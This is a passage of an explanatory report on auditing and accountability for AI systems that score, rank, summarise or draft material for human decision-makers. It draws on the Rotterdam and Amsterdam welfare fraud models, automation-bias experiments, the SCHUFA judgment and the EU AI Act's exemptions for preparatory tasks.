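# Auditing and accountability of AI systems that prepare decisions

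## What it means for a system to prepare a decision, and who is involved

Many organisations use AI systems that score, rank, flag or summarise cases for a person who then makes the formal decision. A welfare office may use one to choose whose benefits to re-examine, and an interior ministry may use one to summarise an asylum interview for the official who will grant or refuse the claim. The term "preparatory system" describes such tools but has no settled meaning in law or research. The nearest legal term is "preparatory task", in the EU's AI Act. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls decision-making "semi-automated" when software selects cases for human review or suggests an outcome. Australia's Robodebt scheme falls outside the label because the government applied fixed rules to the income that welfare claimants reported, with no compliance officer involved. It wrongly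 accused about 400,000 people of misreporting their income.

When a system prepares a decision, an official still signs it and can answer for it. Other people, usually earlier and elsewhere, chose the data, scoring method and cut-off that brought the case to that official.

### A fraud score in Rotterdam

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a machine-learning model to help choose whose benefits to re-examine. The consultancy Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. Outsiders know this model unusually well because the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining it. The city released the code and eventually the model file, and it accidentally included the training data in a web page of charts.

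Developers trained the model on the records of 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, each labelled as fraud or no fraud. The fraud label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. Each record held 315 variables, among them age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and the length of the person's last relationship. Fifty-four were caseworkers' own impressions. Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED report in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) that any remark a caseworker wrote in the comment field became a 1 and a blank became a 0, so a note that a claimant "shows no desire to achieve results" counted the same as a note with the opposite meaning. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes were used to calculate a fraud score. Another variable stored the claimant's native language as a number. Half the people in the data had a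 0 there, and the city could not explain what 0 meant.

Training produced 500 decision trees. Each is a series of up to nine questions about a person that ends in a number, and each tree corrects for errors left by the earlier ones. To score a recipient, the software combines the 500 numbers and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. A higher score means a higher estimated chance of rule-breaking. Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman of 61 whom the model had flagged, later typed her details into a reconstruction of it, as the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) recounts. The score started at 0.3483, the value for an average person. Entering that she had no plan for finding work raised it, and twenty years at the same address lowered it. Changing the gender from male to female brought it to 0.5123. Her final score was 0.643, which counted as high risk.

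Officials then ranked every recipient by score. The top tenth, roughly 3,000 people, counted as high risk, and in an average year the city investigated the 1,000 or so with the highest scores. Before an investigation began, no official had asked whether that particular person had broken a rule.

According to Annemarie de Rotte, director of the city's income department, human consultants on the city's staff assessed everyone the model had flagged and decided whether to remove a benefit. Claimants first received an invitation to a "re-examination", the city's preferred word, and a demand for papers. In some cases investigators visited claimants' homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes. Imane, a mother of three whom the model had ranked as high risk, brought the wrong bank statements to her interview in October 2021 and refused to log in to her account in front of the investigators. They suspended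 her benefits until she sent the right statements two days later. Ceelie had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. Her case took more than five months to close, and the investigators found nothing.

Claimants could not tell why they had been selected. A man whom the reporters call Oran received a letter in 2018 and learned his scores only in 2021, five months after he asked for them. His file showed that the city had selected him because it was checking single men that year, not because of the model.

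### Thresholds and errors

The threshold is the score above which the office flags a case. A false positive is a flagged person whose case did not warrant it, and a false negative is an unflagged person whose case did. Rotterdam's own figures allow a rough count of both. When the city investigated people at random, it found some irregularity in about 21 percent of cases, and its internal evaluation rated the model 50 percent better than random selection. If the office flags the 100 highest-scoring people out of 1,000 recipients, and this advantage holds among them, about 32 of the 100 would have an irregularity, compared with 21 in a random hundred.

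| | Irregularity | No irregularity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 68 (false positives) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 178 (false negatives) | 722 | 900 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

Suppose the office now lowers the threshold until the system flags 200 people and catches 58 irregularities. False negatives fall from 178 to 152, and false positives rise from 68 to 142. With the same model, moving the threshold in either direction reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Where to set it depends on how many investigators the office has and how much harm it thinks each kind of error does, so it can't be determined from the training data.

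The threshold is also easy to get wrong. In 2023 Amsterdam piloted its own model, Smart Check, on new welfare applications, with a threshold of 0.56. More than half of the cases in the model's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers without the model had flagged only about 7 percent of people. The model flagged too many people in the pilot, and Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold had been too low.

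A "false positive rate" is hard to interpret without knowing which group it refers to. In the table above, 68 percent of the flagged people are false positives, but the office wrongly flags fewer than 9 percent of the people who have done nothing wrong. The two measures can also give opposite results when comparing groups. Amsterdam's first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged 44 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26 percent of the Dutch ones. But among the applicants it flagged, the flag was wrong for 40 percent of the Dutch and 33 percent of the non-Dutch.

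The 900 people below the line are hidden cases, since the model's ranking gives nobody a reason to look at them. Rotterdam could estimate how many irregularities were among them only because it kept investigating a random sample. An office that investigates only the people the model flags will discover false positives but never false negatives.

### Forms of prepared material

A score is one of several things that can land on a decision-maker's desk.

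- A score attaches a number to a person or case. France's family benefits fund, CNAF, has used one since 2010 to look for overpayments, and Amnesty International puts the number of people living in households that receive its benefits at 32 million.
- A rank places the case among others. A Rotterdam recipient could move up the list without any change in his own life, because other people's scores had fallen.
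- A flag is a yes-or-no label. Smart Check used 15 data points to mark an application "research-worthy" or not.
- A shortlist contains only the cases that go forward. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps select claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).
- A summary replaces a long document with a short one. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews.
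- Draft reasons give the official a position to approve or amend. Three English councils are trying out a planning tool that provides an initial assessment of applications such as loft conversions, which an officer must review, as Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system* (2026) describes.
- Form fields set the headings under which the decision-maker has to write. British immigration judges may have Microsoft's Copilot list the issues in dispute and fill a decision template with them, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. Their instructions forbid using it for analysis.

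When a system produces summaries, an official reads something about every claimant, and any error is in the text the official reads. Scores differ because a threshold can leave some cases unflagged. In pilots, the Home Office estimated that its tool for summarising asylum interviews could save 23 minutes per case. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) reports that caseworkers received the tool in April 2026 and that 45 of the 203 summaries the ministry checked had failed. Claimants may correct the transcript of their interview, but they never see the summary. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found that specialists had checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot.

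The organisations that run these tools all say that people make the decisions. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, on the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page, states that there is "no automated decision-making". A British minister, Alex Norris, told Parliament in April 2026 that officials cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). The Department for Work and Pensions promises that its staff will always decide. These assurances are accurate about who signs the decision. But Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, objects that the human often appears only at the end of a chain, reviewing output that earlier choices have shaped. Rotterdam supports him on at least one point, since a consultant there could clear a flagged person but had no say over anyone who was not on the list. How far prepared material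 sways a reader who is free to reject it, and when the law treats the preparation as the decision, are separate questions.

### The parties

The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses it in its work. One organisation can be both, as Rotterdam was after it took over Accenture's model. Even when there are two organisations, their roles can be hard to separate. In Denmark, the company NNIT develops fraud-control algorithms for the body that helps administer state benefits, to that body's specifications. When researchers asked NNIT about the contract, it cited confidentiality, according to their account on the Global Investigative Journalism Network's site.

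Amsterdam's Smart Check project shows the other parties involved. The city built the system in house, at an estimated cost of €500,000, and paid the consultancy Deloitte another €35,000, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). One employee checked the flag, another investigated, and a third, the decision-maker, granted or refused the application. The affected people were the applicants, represented by a 15-member council that included benefit recipients. The council won the removal of age and some other variables, and in March 2022 called for the city to drop the project. The city went ahead, ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and stopped in November 2023 because the pilot had shown bias and no gain in accuracy. Auditors examine a system against a stated standard and report what they find. Deloitte and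 the city's data protection officer reviewed Smart Check before the pilot, and journalists tested it afterwards with the city's help. The expected beneficiaries were the city, which had projected savings of €2.4 million a year, and up to 125 residents it hoped to keep out of debt collection.

The person who signs a decision often knows less about the system than anyone else involved. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a civil servant had to review by hand each person the tax authority's model had marked as a fraud risk. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the reviewer received no information about why the score was high. In *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology", 2021), Rotterdam's audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found too little coordination between the people who developed the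 city's algorithms and those who used them.

Whether staff can tell why a system flagged a case is partly a design choice. Amsterdam picked a type of model that lets staff see which data led to a flag, and it trained them to resist automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other evidence. Even so, the employee who signed the decision worked from a colleague's advice.

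### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability narrowly enough to check against a case. He describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He avoids the word "sanction", since an ombudsman with no power to punish can still get people redress. Transparency alone does not meet the definition, because an entry in a public register may help a forum but obliges nobody to answer questions.

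Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the scheme to AI as a sequence of request, answer, debate, judgement and sanction, and adds a final step in which someone changes the system. In this version, the forum questions a responsible party about the AI. That matters for systems that prepare decisions, because a model cannot owe anyone an explanation, and several people might each assume that someone else owes it.

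In Rotterdam, the accountability relationship that worked best concerned the signed decision. Investigators had accused Oran of fraud over a family loan, and the city tried to recover €6,000. He appealed twice, cleared his name in June 2021 and got the money back. The court was a forum in the full sense because it could question the city and overturn what it had done. But Oran learned why the city had selected him through a separate request for his file, not through the litigation.

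The city answered to its audit office, the Rekenkamer, for how it selected people to investigate. The audit office found that nobody held final responsibility for the city's algorithms, that nobody could trace how developers had settled ethical questions in the fraud model, and that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. The city's executive accepted all six of its recommendations. Audit offices can usually expose and advise but not enforce, as Bovens observes, so an elected body has to apply the pressure. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after changing its variables four times, and by 2023 was choosing people for investigation at random. Ceelie, meanwhile, was considering suing the city over its use of the algorithm.

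## How prepared material shapes the decision

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject no applicant without human review. Reviewers there are free to disagree with the tool, but it may still change their decisions, since it can determine which cases they see and in what order. A score can pull a reviewer's own estimate towards it. A summary can leave out a fact that would have changed her mind, and a form may have no place for the reason she wanted to give.

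### Selection

In a hypothetical example, an employer receives 10,000 applications, 500 of them from qualified people. A screening tool shows the recruiter the 400 highest-scoring applicants, 200 of whom are qualified.

| Illustrative figures | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to the recruiter | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Hidden | 300 | 9,300 | 9,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

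Suppose a hiring tool suggests 400 applicants to a recruiter, and 200 of them are qualified, out of 500 qualified people in the pool. Even if she judges all 400 correctly, the employer loses the 300 qualified applicants she never sees. She overrules the tool on half of its suggestions, which looks like vigorous oversight, but the rate would also be 50 percent if the pool had held only those 200 qualified people. The overrule rate covers only the applicants the tool suggested, so it doesn't measure how many qualified people the tool left out.

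Faulty ranking accounts for only part of the loss. A list of 400 cannot hold 500 qualified people, so even a perfect ranking would have left out 100. The other 200 lost their places to unqualified applicants. The tool still finds far more qualified people than the recruiter would by reading applications in order of arrival. If she can read only 400 that way, she should expect to find about 20 qualified people.

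A tool may also favour some applicants for reasons unrelated to the job. Xu (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models consistently favour CVs they wrote over CVs by humans or other models, even when the content is equally good. In Xu's simulations, an applicant who used the same model as the employer was 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than an equally qualified applicant with a human-written CV. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist would see good CVs and have no reason to suspect a problem.

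### Ordering

A ranked list works like a selection tool whenever the reader stops before the end. If the recruiter above has time for only 100 of her 400 CVs, the order determines which ones she opens. She finds about 50 qualified people if they are spread evenly through the list, and 100 if the tool ranks them at the top. Rotterdam's investigators also stopped partway, reaching only about the top third of the high-risk group in an average year.

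The point where a reader stops going through CVs is harder to trace than a threshold, because nobody sets it and it changes with her workload. Unless the software logs which files she opened, a CV she rejected and a CV she never reached look the same in the records.

### Anchoring on a score

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have already seen. A caseworker who would have found a €150 birthday transfer unremarkable may look at it differently in a file headed "0.643, high risk".

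Researchers usually study the pull of automated advice as part of automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the older literature. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and distinguished complacency (relying on automated advice) from bias (adopting it without checking independently). They attributed both to where people direct their attention, and found that people skip the check most often when they have a lot else to think about. An official with sixty files a day may therefore be less likely to check a score than one with ten. Language models add fluent explanations to their advice, which make it seem more credible.

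Telling reviewers to disregard the score, or any other prior information, may do harm because it can also remove useful corrections. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI systems as reviewers and found that a false claim from an earlier screening stage could change the reviewer's verdict even when the reviewer could inspect the evidence itself. Suppressing that effect also removed cases in which the earlier claim had corrected the reviewer. The experiment does not show that people behave the same way, but it matters to any organisation that plans to use one model to catch another's errors.

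### Omission from a summary

Omissions from a summary are harder to catch than false statements, because a careful reader can check a statement against the original but has nothing to alert her to what was left out. Suppose an asylum seeker tells her interviewer that police arrested her and, a week later, her brother, and the summary mentions only her own arrest. The caseworker could find the omission by reading the whole transcript, but then the summary would save no time. The claimant could spot it immediately, but in Britain she never sees the summary.

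Search tools also omit material. JudgeGPT, an assistant for Pakistani trial judges, answers a question by picking the ten most relevant passages from a database of 129,235 documents, mostly court rulings. A ruling that the software ranks eleventh does not reach the judge unless she finds it another way.

Omissions matter less when the decision-maker also reads the source material. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for American bail hearings, reduces an arrestee's criminal record and age to three numbers and ignores everything else. *Triage Score* (2026), which analyses a randomised trial of the score in Utah, notes that judges there also had the affidavits setting out the grounds for each arrest. A judge who reads the affidavit can consider information that the score leaves out.

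### Software that fixes which reasons an official can record

For more than a decade, officials who decided American disability claims worked in the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). It was not an AI system and produced no score, but it determined which lines of reasoning an official could put on record. A template that a language model fills in can do the same. According to an archive note on the Social Security Administration's *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)*, DCPS has replaced eCAT.

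State agencies make the initial decision on a claim, following five steps that federal regulations lay down:

1. If the claimant is doing substantial paid work, the examiner refuses the claim, however severe the illness.
2. If the claimant has no severe impairment, the examiner refuses.
3. If the impairment matches an entry on the agency's list of disabling conditions, the examiner allows the claim.
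4. If the claimant can still do work he or she did before, the examiner refuses.
5. The examiner asks whether the claimant could do any other work, given age, education, experience and remaining abilities, and allows the claim if the answer is no.

Examiners assess a disability claim in steps and stop at the first one that settles it. eCAT led them through these steps on a series of screens with required fields, and each entry determined what came next. For example, recording that a claimant was working brought up a set of questions about work. The program then produced a Disability Determination Explanation, the official account of why the agency had allowed or refused the claim. Judges who heard an appeal read this document.

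The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) was broadly favourable about the tool. Most staff at the offices its inspectors visited had to use it. New examiners, who made up nearly 18 percent of the state workforce, found it hard to miss a step when using it. Hearing offices received better-documented files. But an internal study at one state agency in 2008 found no significant change in the quality of decisions.

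The rule change concerned the fifth step, where examiners consult a set of medical-vocational rules. Some of these rules "direct" the result, meaning that a claimant who fits the profile gets the answer the rule prescribes. Rule 204.00 applies to people whose limitations don't involve physical strength, such as anxiety or poor eyesight. Under the Social Security Administration's *Using Rule 204.00 as a Framework for a Determination* (2024), a section of the staff manual, this rule can never direct a result. Examiners may use it only as a "framework", or guidance, and must still assess the person. In one of the manual's two examples, a 35-year-old former dishwasher with depression, who needed constant prompting and could not get on with colleagues, qualifies as disabled. In the other, a 30-year-old former shop clerk with anxiety does not, because medication helps and the clerk can still work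 with colleagues, though not with the public.

In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026) reports that the agency built this restriction into the software without amending the regulation. With version 9.0 of eCAT, which it explained to staff in Administrative Message 14056, it prevented examiners from inadvertently using Rule 204.00 to direct a result. Talbert is concerned about appeals. If the software blocks a line of reasoning, that reasoning never appears in the official explanation, and a court cannot tell whether the examiner rejected it or could not enter it. He argues that some changes of this kind should go through the public consultation that American law requires for new rules.

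The eCAT change looks fairly benign. The manual cites rulings from 1983 and 1985, which suggests that the agency was enforcing an interpretation it already held, and the block probably kept some claimants from being refused without a proper look at their abilities. But an equally small configuration change could have blocked a lawful argument, and the files would have looked just as orderly. Talbert's stronger example is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which removed the option to recommend release from the tool it uses to assess people it may detain. He cites one study that estimated the change cut releases by half.

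Officials can also work around such software. In one state agency, the eCAT team had trained only one of the four offices. In the other three, most examiners decided the claim first and filled in the screens afterwards, and the explanation did not always contain their full reasoning. eCAT influenced those decisions less than its designers intended, and anyone reading the file would have seen a step-by-step analysis that the examiner had put together after deciding.

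The replacement system still structures the record. Under the Social Security Administration's *General* (2025), a manual section on medical evaluation, a consultant picks the period under review from a drop-down list, writes the evaluation and ticks a box to confirm that the medical part is complete. The list includes "Other period(s)", which lets a consultant record a case the designers did not foresee.

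### Measuring influence

The influence of an output is the difference between the decision a person makes with it and the decision they would have made without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner et al., 2025) writes these two decisions as D(1) and D(0). For example, a judge's decision can be coded 1 for cash bail and 0 for release without it. The influence of a risk score on one case, D(1) − D(0), is then 1 if the score led to bail, −1 if it led to release, and 0 if it did not change the decision. Nobody can observe both decisions in the same case, because a judge cannot unsee the score. Researchers therefore show the output in a random share of cases and compare the decisions in the two groups.

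The override rate, the share of cases in which the official departs from the output, is much easier to get because any case-management system can count overrides. But it gives no information about D(0), as two illustrative offices show.

| Illustrative figures | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Officials agree with the tool when they see its output | 90% | 90% |
| They would have agreed with it anyway | 90% | 50% |
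| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Rise in agreement that the output caused | 0 points | 40 points |

A low override rate could mean that staff defer to the tool, or that the same obvious facts lead both to the same result. A high rate does not prove independence either. In the hiring example, the recruiter overruled the tool half the time, yet the tool changed the result for roughly 204 applicants. Without it, she would have read 400 applications in order of arrival and accepted about 20 people, about 8 of whom were also among the tool's 200. About 192 people therefore got through because of the tool, and 12 whom she would have found on her own did not get through. Estimating such effects in a real office requires examining a sample of the hidden cases.

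An average can hide a score's effect on individual decisions. If a score leads a judge to require bail from 50 people she would have released without it, and to release 50 others from whom she would have required bail, it changes 100 outcomes but leaves the overall bail rate the same. The rate of agreement with the recommendation is a more sensitive measure, provided it is compared with the rate in a group that did not see the recommendation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. Taken alone, that rate also includes people who would have reached the same answer unaided.

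### Experiments with people who use AI output

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran one of the largest trials of officials using a language model, which The Decoder describes in *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. The trial covered 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts, about half of the country's trial judges. One group received JudgeGPT, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, and six 90-minute lectures on what to use it for and how to check its answers. A second group received the tool and only a general seminar on technology and law. A control group attended the same seminar but did not receive the tool.

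Access to JudgeGPT did little without the special training. Over 40 weeks, untrained judges logged in about 20 times, against nearly 60 for trained judges. At moderate levels of exposure to trained judges, a district resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3 percent. Appeals fell slightly relative to the number of cases resolved, and the researchers found no increase in gender or religious bias in the language of judgments. In about a fifth of requests, judges asked the tool to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own. Training made them more likely to decide the case themselves and use the tool to write up the decision. The trial is good evidence on productivity but weaker evidence on influence as defined above, since neither faster judgments nor fewer appeals can show whether a particular litigant would have won without JudgeGPT.

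*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of a recommendation. The researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and analysed 1,526 screening tasks that 528 of them completed. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Independent raters had judged these four CVs to be about equally good. The fifth was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check. A participant who passed the check therefore chose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

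Participants did the first task without AI. In the others they saw recommendations that the researchers had simulated, some neutral and some favouring one group. For the "moderate" bias, the researchers copied the strength of the preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking CVs. In the "severe" condition, every recommendation went to one group. The results for eight well-paid occupations, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, were these:

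| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Chance that a participant favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost exactly, whichever group it favoured, but resisted severe bias slightly. Even among those who called the recommendations poor, the chance of favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs fell by 44.6 percent when the recommendations were severely biased against White candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference in an exploratory analysis. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand raised the selection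 of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by about 13 percent, although none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at an arrestee's first hearing whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature. Software calculated the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation based on it for every arrestee, but the judge saw them only in a random half of cases. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, and the researchers call its results interim.

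The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. The judge agreed with it nearly as often without seeing it as when it was shown. Showing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 10. The disagreement rate alone could therefore lead someone to overestimate how often the score swayed the judge.

The researchers could not directly check whether the score improved decisions, because when the judge demands bail, nobody finds out how the arrestee would have behaved after release on a signature. Randomisation gets around this by making the share of people who would have stayed out of trouble about the same in both groups, so any increase in correct releases must equal the fall in unnecessary bail. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the judge releases 600 who commit no new crime when using the score and 580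 without it. Unnecessary bail is then 20 cases lower with the score, even though nobody knows the total. On this measure, the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. Following the score without a judge would have produced more unnecessary bail, and so would following Llama 3, a language model far weaker than those of 2026. The researchers estimate that even the best rule for choosing when to show the score would have cut the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point.

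An average effect near zero can hide different effects on different groups. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the same trial, also found little overall effect, but it found suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women regardless of their risk and stricter towards men with high scores.

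### Why the effects differ

The CV experiment and the bail trial differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Wilson and colleagues matched their candidates, so nothing in the CVs gave participants a reason to go against the recommendation, and it worked as a tiebreaker. A judge at a bail hearing has facts about the arrestee that may weigh against the score, and in Dane County the score tended to be harsher than the judge. Participants in the CV experiment also had about a minute per serious candidate, which the researchers chose to match the pace of real CV screening, and they earned $8.65 for hypothetical decisions that nobody would appeal. Neither study can show which of these differences matters most. I would expect the CV result to be the better guide for an office in which staff rush through near-identical files, but that is an inference from the designs.

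An office can measure how much a tool influences its staff by copying Dane County's design and withholding the output in a random share of cases. The comparison gets harder as staff gain experience with the tool. An official who has seen thousands of scores may have learned to assess cases the way the scoring model does, and may decide much the same way when the score is missing, so the measured influence would be too small. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to define and test the effect of advice in that situation. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that earlier cases do not affect later ones, and they limited their analysis to first arrests to make that assumption more credible.

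## Where the law separates preparing a decision from making it

A score or summary can influence a decision to varying degrees, but under most laws it either counts as a "decision" or does not. These laws attach rights and duties to decisions, so an organisation whose software only prepared one may owe the affected person much less.

The Dutch General Administrative Law Act explicitly bars people from appealing separately against a step that prepares a decision, unless the step directly affects them in its own right. Oran, the Rotterdam claimant whom investigators accused of fraud, could challenge the city's demand for €6,000, but his selection for investigation was probably only a step in preparing that demand.

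Two EU laws differ in how they separate preparing a decision from making it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, distinguishes decisions that software made without real human involvement from other decisions. The AI Act's rules depend much more on the task the provider built the software to do than on who gives final approval.

### The SCHUFA judgment

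SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, uses personal data to calculate the probability that someone will repay a debt and supplies the figure to lenders. One lender refused credit to a consumer, called OQ in the court papers, because of a SCHUFA score. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, OQ then asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to delete data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

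OQ complained to the Hesse state data protection authority, which took no action against SCHUFA, and then sued in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it could be.

Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The law firm TLT sets out how the CJEU dealt with each element:

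1. The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and this clearly amounted to profiling.
3. The effect on the consumer was significant because a bank that received a poor score refused the loan "in almost all cases".

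The court found that the automation occurred in SCHUFA's part of the process and that the harm arose in the bank's part. Because the court treated the score itself as a decision, the result would have been the same if a bank employee had signed the refusal.

Under the ruling, a score counts as a decision only where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract, in the wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons. According to the National Law Review, it is enough that the score makes the person ineligible in practice, even if it does not automatically trigger a refusal.

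The court's main concern was a gap in protection. If the score had counted only as a preparatory act and the bank's refusal as the only decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ the extra information that people can demand about automated decisions. Even if the bank had owed OQ that information, it would generally not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person does not object. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the judgment extends the article to service providers that generate a score for someone else to use.

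That leaves SCHUFA in an odd position, since whether it is making decisions depends on what its customers do with its scores. The court set no percentage for "strongly". A decision-maker who rejects 30 percent of recommendations, as the Dane County judge did, would be hard to describe as following them in almost all cases, but a wide range of higher agreement rates is left unsettled. "Almost all cases" also measures only agreement, so a bank that refused the same people after reading their payslips would produce the same figure. An applicant who could never run an experiment on a bank can at least use the CJEU's approach, though it may catch some lenders who reached their own view.

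The case went back to Wiesbaden, where the court had to decide whether an exemption in German law permitted this kind of scoring.

### Article 22 as it now stands

The GDPR allows a solely automated decision with significant effects only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

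Article 22 does not apply to a decision made by a person who properly reviews the case. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities have endorsed, the reviewer must at least consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result, so a token signature is not enough.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as intended to cut businesses' compliance costs. The proposal would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to significant, solely automated decisions into a list of situations in which they are lawful. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision, so a regulator could no longer object that a lender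 had staff able to handle the application. The proposal does not change the word "decision", so it would not undo the SCHUFA judgment.

None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament agrees on its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two institutions adopt a text, the original 2016 wording applies, as the CJEU has interpreted it.

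With Rotterdam's fraud model, the choice of whom to investigate was almost fully automated. Article 22 would cover that choice only if an investigation, which involves demands for bank statements and possibly home visits, affects a claimant as seriously as a refused loan does. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle whether an investigation is that serious. If it is not, the only relevant decision is the later one to cut the benefit, which a human consultant made.

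### The four exemptions in the AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including recruitment, public benefits, credit, asylum and the courts. A system intended for a listed use is normally high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) describes the resulting duties. The provider must manage the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, assess whether the system conforms to the Act, declare that it does, affix the CE mark and register the system. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system and tell affected people about its use.

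The AI Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any automated processing of personal data, so a system built on fixed rules, like Robodebt's, could fall under the GDPR but not the AI Act.

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider avoid high-risk status if it intends the system to do one of four things. The examples come from the preamble to the Act and from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May:

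- (a) perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- (b) improve the result of something a person has already finished, such as correcting the grammar of a written decision;
- (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the finished assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
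- (d) perform a preparatory task to an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

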